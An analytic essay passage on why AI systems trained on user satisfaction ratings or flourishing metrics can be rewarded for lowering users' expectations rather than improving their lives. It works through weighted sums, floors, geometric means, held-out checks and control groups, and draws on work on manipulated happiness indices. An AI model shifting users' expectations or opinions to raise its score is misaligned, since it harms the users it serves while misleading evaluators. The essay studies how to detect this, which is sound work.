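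Fletcher points out that an objective-list theory doesn't license anyone to impose its goods on people. Friendship could be good for a man even if others should leave him alone. Once a company turns the list into a target, however, it rewards a system for persuading him to seek friendship. Whoever writes the list decides which changes in users the system is rewarded for. Taken literally as a target, Parfit's sample list would reward a system for making childless people want children, while Fletcher's would not.

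Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, wants to judge companies and AI systems by how much they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, partly because a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped create. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, arguing that people must first settle whose flourishing counts, which parts of it to measure and who may legitimately decide, because a formula written earlier would only hide those choices.

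## Do several targets resist better than one?

A company that trusts neither ratings nor objective measures alone can use both in a plural target, which is a target made of several measures. It can add the measures into one score, require each to reach some minimum, or train on some and hold the others back as checks. These arrangements differ in how well they stop a system from changing its users instead of improving their lives.

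### Adding the measures up

In the earlier example, a user reports a satisfaction of 4, which is 5 plus her circumstances (6) minus her expectations (7). With its 10 units of effort, the system can either raise her circumstances by one point or lower her expectations by five.

Suppose the company now adds an outside measure of her circumstances. It gives her report a weight of *w* and her circumstances the rest:

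Score = *w* × report + (1 − *w*) × circumstances

If the system puts everything into her circumstances, both measures rise by 1, so the score rises by *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 whatever the weights are. If it puts everything into her expectations, her report rises by 5 and her circumstances don't change, so the score rises by 5*w*.

| Weight on her report (*w*) | Gain from improving circumstances | Gain from lowering expectations |
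| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, a unit of effort spent on lowering her expectations gains 2.5 times as much as a unit spent on her circumstances. Lowering her expectations gains more whenever 5*w* is greater than 1, that is, when her report has a weight above 0.2. Because this is true of every unit, the system puts all its effort into her expectations, even though the company may think it has given her life as much importance as her opinion of it.

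The threshold of 0.2 is the effort needed to lower expectations by a point divided by the effort needed to improve circumstances by a point (2 ÷ 10). If a more persuasive version of the system could lower expectations with 1 unit of effort per point, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and weights that had been safe might no longer be. The threshold also depends on the scales used, and would be about 0.02 if the company scored her report out of 100 and left circumstances on a scale of 10.

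Somebody also has to choose the weights. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users and communities to keep the power to decide what an AI system optimises. That is attractive for other reasons, but a system can also change a user's opinion about the weights. If a user gives her report a weight of 0.1, the system can gain at most 1 point, but it can gain 5 if it first persuades her that only her feelings count.

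### Setting minimum requirements

The company could set a minimum, or floor, for her circumstances instead of adding them to the score. The system would then maximise her report, provided her circumstances reached the floor. The result depends on how high the floor is.

| Requirement | Effort on circumstances | Effort on expectations | Circumstances | Expectations | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
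| Circumstances must not worsen | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| They must rise by half a point | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| They must rise by one point | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| They must rise by one point, and the system has 20 units | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 10 |

A rule that her circumstances must not worsen makes no difference, since lowering her expectations doesn't worsen them. A rule that they must rise by a point works, but only because it uses up all 10 units of effort. With 20 units, the system meets the requirement and uses the other 10 to lower her expectations. So a floor can guarantee her some improvement without removing the incentive to change her.

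The company would also have to know how much improvement is possible. No plan could raise her circumstances by 1.5 points with 10 units. For someone with a progressive illness, even excellent care may only slow the decline, and such care would be classed as a failure under a rule that health must rise.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a more elaborate rule. They call the gain in people's flourishing divided by the resources spent on it the "return on flourishing". They would normally approve an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

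- The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension of flourishing falls below an agreed threshold.
- No group of people suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other weights, measures and time spans.
- No feasible alternative does better.

If the user's report and her circumstances are two dimensions with equal weights, lowering her expectations gains 2.5 points, or 0.25 per unit of effort, compared with 0.1 for improving her circumstances. Neither dimension falls and no group loses, so the plan meets every condition except perhaps the fourth. The rule protects her only if an evaluator tests other weights and finds that improving her circumstances does better when her report's weight is below 0.2, or that lowering her expectations gains nothing when her report is left out.

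Multiplying the measures is another way to stop a high score from hiding a low one. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark of chatbots' answers that combines seven dimensions by their geometric mean, which for two measures is the square root of their product. Our user's score starts at √(4 × 6) = 4.9. Improving her circumstances raises it to √(5 × 7) = 5.9, and lowering her expectations raises it to √(9 × 6) = 7.3. Adding a point to the lowest measure raises the score most, and when a user is unhappy with her life, that measure may well be her own report.

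### Keeping a measure out of training

A company could instead train the system on her report and show the measure of her circumstances only to evaluators. After a year, they would find that her report had risen from 4 to 9 while her circumstances had stayed at 6. That gap is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that her expectations fell. The system is not rewarded for distorting the held-back measure or for improving it, so the check helps her only if somebody acts on it.

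Using the check to choose between versions of the system can make it unreliable. Suppose the company scraps any version that fails and trains another, and that a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Choosing versions this way makes the check part of the target, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. To avoid this, the company would need a fresh check for the final version, preferably run by people who had no part in choosing that version.

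Economists have given governments similar advice about happiness surveys. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) argues that a government should use them to diagnose problems and as one input among several, but should not tie policy decisions directly to the results. He hopes people will then keep answering truthfully, since he knows of no survey method that makes it in their interest to do so. Honesty solves only part of the problem here, because a user whose expectations have fallen can honestly report a 9.

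### Twelve questions and one mood

Adding measures helps less if they all move together. Suppose a user answers 12 questions on topics such as her happiness, health and friendships, and scores 6 on each. She then becomes a more generous rater and scores 7 on each. The average rises by a point, just as a single question would have. The new scores also satisfy a rule that every score must improve. If the company held back six of the questions as a check, those six rise too. A better mood or more trust in whoever is asking could have the same effect.

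A standard formula describes how much repetition helps. If the errors in *k* questions correlate with one another at *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many questions with unrelated errors:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, averaging reduces chance errors only as much as 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent questions would. Even a thousand questions would be equivalent to fewer than 2. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a push that moves every answer in the same direction.

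Real well-being scales overlap considerably. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (2021), Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,213 adults across three online studies. The scales covered pleasant and unpleasant feelings, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires and two kinds of objective good, one involving things like realising one's creative potential and the other involving wealth, beauty, sex and status. After the researchers corrected for unreliable measurement, the correlations between the five scales ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, and a statistical analysis suggested that they shared one common factor.

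Participants rated their own attainments, so even the "objective" scores were self-reports. Margolis and colleagues suggest that a generally upbeat person may answer every scale favourably. All five scales also correlated, at 0.25 to 0.49, with a test of socially desirable responding, the habit of giving answers that make one look good.

Other studies have found even more overlap. The Center for the Advancement of Well-Being cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between measures of pleasure and measures of "eudaimonic" well-being, which includes meaning and personal growth. In *Exploring constructs of well-being, happiness and quality of life*, one general factor explained about 80% of the variance in several widely used measures. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* looked for a halo effect, in which a favourable overall impression influences more specific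 ratings. People who showed a stronger halo effect when rating their own personalities also reported more satisfaction with life as a whole and with its separate parts.

But the amount of overlap depends on the method. Goodman (2017), in *Measuring well being*, cites research that used a more flexible statistical technique and found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.60 between subjective, psychological and social well-being. No correlation exceeded 0.71 in replications with Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples.

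These correlations don't measure how much protection several self-reports give. They compare different people, and the scores may be correlated because people with friends and good health really are happier. A company needs to know whether its system can shift all of one person's answers at once, and only an experiment that changes what people use can show that.

The chatbot trials suggest that a chatbot can affect people's answers on different subjects differently. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots raised engagement ratings but not well-being scores, and Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic one left people less satisfied with their social interactions. A company that asked a user about the chatbot, her friends and her life might therefore notice an effect that it would miss with one question. Extra questions probably help more when a product has changed her view of one thing than when it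 has changed her general outlook.

### How a government could distort a happiness index

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, make the case for many indicators in a different setting. They consider a government whose official goal is to raise a national happiness index based on a survey of citizens' life satisfaction. Britain, France, Germany and China had recently said they wanted to pursue national happiness. Frey and Gallus accept that such surveys work well when nothing depends on the results. For example, people who report being happy smile more, live longer and are less likely to kill themselves. But they predict that the index will stop being trustworthy once it becomes a goal.

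Citizens would have a reason to misreport how happy they are. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government could understate her happiness to punish the politicians in power, and a right-wing voter could exaggerate his to support them. Nobody else can observe how happy they are, so they would face no penalty for lying except perhaps a guilty conscience. Frey and Gallus don't predict whether the index would end up too high or too low, because that depends on how many people misreport in each direction and by how much.

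The government would have opportunities at every stage of the survey:

- **Before the survey**, it could use the media to improve people's view of the economy.
- **In the questionnaire**, it could change the order of the questions. Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, notes that asking about politics first can lower reported happiness.
- **In the sample**, it could leave out prisoners and include tourists.
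- **In the fieldwork**, it could chase missing replies from people who are probably happy and ignore those from areas of high unemployment.
- **In the analysis**, it could discard very low scores as insincere, or simply alter the answers.
- **In the announcement**, it could switch to a more flattering measure, such as the share of time people spend feeling unhappy, brain scans or blood pressure.

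Only the first of these works by changing citizens. The others change the figures, as a company does by asking for ratings mainly when users are likely to be pleased.

Frey and Stutzer's earlier paper, *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010), comes closer to the problem with learning systems. They imagine a government that lowers people's material aspirations to make them humble, so that they appreciate what they get later, and another that induces everyone to take a "happiness pill". They argue that a policy of maximising happiness can't determine whether to allow such methods, and that citizens would have to decide this in advance, when they agree on the basic rules of government.

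Objective statistics are harder to falsify because outsiders can check them. Frey points out that national income is based largely on market transactions, which a statistician can observe. People also have little reason to fake their purchases, since they would end up with things they didn't want. A happiness score has no observable fact behind it, so a government could delete a few unhappy answers, or invent some happy ones, with little risk of being caught.

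Governments still manipulate objective statistics. Frey and Gallus describe governments that leave the long-term unemployed out of the unemployment figures and move public debt to bodies outside their own accounts. Frey cites Argentina, which reported inflation of 9.7% when the true rate was about 24%. Outsiders could tell that the official figure was wrong because anyone can look at prices.

Frey and Gallus therefore want governments to publish many indicators, including national income, unemployment, inflation and the distribution of income. Politicians would struggle to distort them all at once, and observers could notice when one moved out of line with the rest. Frey also wants trade unions, environmental groups and others to publish their own happiness indices. He doubts that an independent statistics office would be enough, since formally independent central banks tend to give in to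 governments.

This argument is based on incentives, and none of these papers tests it. Their examples of actual manipulation concern economic statistics. Frey and Gallus don't compare governments that rely on one indicator with governments that publish many, or measure how often citizens lie. Publishing many indicators also gives a government more to choose from when it wants good news, and Frey and Gallus count switching to a better-looking index as manipulation. So the list of indicators probably has to be fixed in advance, or someone else has to keep publishing the figures the government would rather drop.

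The argument also assumes that each indicator takes separate work to distort. A government that has falsified its inflation rate still has to falsify its unemployment rate. But a chatbot that makes its user less demanding may raise her answers to all 12 questions at once.

### Checks that would expose a changed user

Suppose a company gives its system to a randomly chosen group of users and withholds it from the rest. All of them start like the woman in the worked example. The table shows what evaluators would find under two versions of the system, assuming that lowered expectations eventually return to 7 and that improvements in circumstances last.

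| Check | Kept off the system | System that lowers expectations | System that improves circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report at the end of the trial | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Outside record of circumstances | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Life now, judged by expectations recorded at the start | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Report much later | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The first row alone makes the wrong system look better. Each of the others puts the systems in the right order.

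Comparing users with **a group kept off the system** shows how much of a change the system caused. Without such a group, evaluators can't separate the system's effect from that of a new job or a recession. Ruan and colleagues observe that these groups are rare in chatbot research, and mention one trial that compared text with voice but had no group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues included such a group, but mainly reported comparisons between chatbots.

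Ruan and colleagues suggest that a workplace introduce an AI system to comparable units in stages over 12 months, so that units still waiting can serve as a comparison. This is easier than denying the system to anyone permanently, but the comparison ends when the last unit gets it, so it would not detect a change that takes two years.

**Judgements recorded beforehand** protect against a change of standard. Before the trial, each user could write down what would count as a good year, such as seeing friends twice a week. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which group the user was in could judge whether it happened. The man with the companion chatbot would have written that he wanted a partner and more friends, and a year later the evaluators would see that he had neither. Making his old wishes the target could lock him into preferences he has outgrown, but using them as a check only leads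 somebody to ask why he changed his mind, and he may have good reasons.

**Delayed outcomes** reveal changes that wear off and mistakes that take time to discover, like those of the people who bought the wrong television. A company could ask users again some months later, ideally after they have spent time without the system. But if the man's contentment is permanent, he will still rate his life 8. The company would also have to track down people who have stopped using its product.

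**Outside records**, such as medical files, exam results or payslips, don't depend on the user's attitude, but they can be hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues warn that a rise in sickness absence or in the use of support services may mean that people are worse off or that they can get help more easily. Friendship leaves few official records. Users would also have to agree to share their records, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

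### What flourishing metrics for AI measure

In 2026 several groups proposed judging AI by its effect on "flourishing", a broad term for how well a person's whole life is going. The metrics they suggest differ greatly in how much they rely on what users say about themselves.

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, recommend a 12-question measure with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They would ideally use it in randomised trials of AI products. Ruan and colleagues, who include Teubner, acknowledge that this measure relies entirely on people's own answers. A trial could therefore show that a product changed what users say about their lives, but researchers would need other evidence to show that their lives had changed. For example, a user who learned not to worry about money might score higher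 on financial security without being more financially secure.

MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) also relies on self-reports. Of 1,025 Americans surveyed, 79% said AI had been a positive influence on their lives overall, and about 4% said it had been negative. The contented man with the companion chatbot would presumably also say it had been positive.

Ruan and colleagues aim to reduce this dependence, partly because surveys are slow and expensive. They list 82 example indicators in six dimensions and label 33 of them (40%) subjective.

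| Dimension | Subjective indicators | Other indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | 5 | 8 |
| Emotional | 7 | 7 |
| Financial | 4 | 9 |
| Relational | 7 | 9 |
| Spiritual | 6 | 5 |
| Planetary | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 49 |

That is a real improvement on 12 out of 12, though the table makes the framework look somewhat better than it is. Some of the 49 other indicators, such as the prevalence of psychological distress and the level of trust in a community, are usually measured by asking people. Many of the rest describe a place rather than a user. Life expectancy, waiting times for mental-health care and the health of forests are worth knowing, but none would show that a chatbot had persuaded one man to stop wanting friends.

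The framework combines the dimensions in a weighted sum, and Ruan and colleagues suggest adding that sum to profit or engagement in an AI system's objective. But they say the framework isn't ready to serve as a reward function, since nobody has calibrated the weights or tested it in the field. They imagine a firm where AI raises output by 15% while workers report less autonomy and meaning in their work. Under their rule, the firm would have to redesign the system instead of counting it as a success. But if the system had also taught the workers to expect less autonomy, their reports might not have fallen, and the firm could have gone ahead.

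*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), scores chatbots on 809 metrics of their behaviour and uses no self-reports. For example, it tests whether a chatbot guides a student's reasoning or just does the work for her. Other language models play teenage and adult users in six-turn conversations, and a further model judges the result. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, and avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. The majority view of human experts matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

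No real users take part in the benchmark, so nobody can raise its scores by becoming easier to please, and none of its 809 metrics records a change in anyone's health, friendships or expectations. The benchmark could work well as a check, kept out of training, for behaviour that other studies have linked to harm, such as encouraging dependence. If developers trained on it, they would be rewarding their chatbots for whatever behaviour the judging model scored highly, and that model disagreed with the experts in about one case in six.
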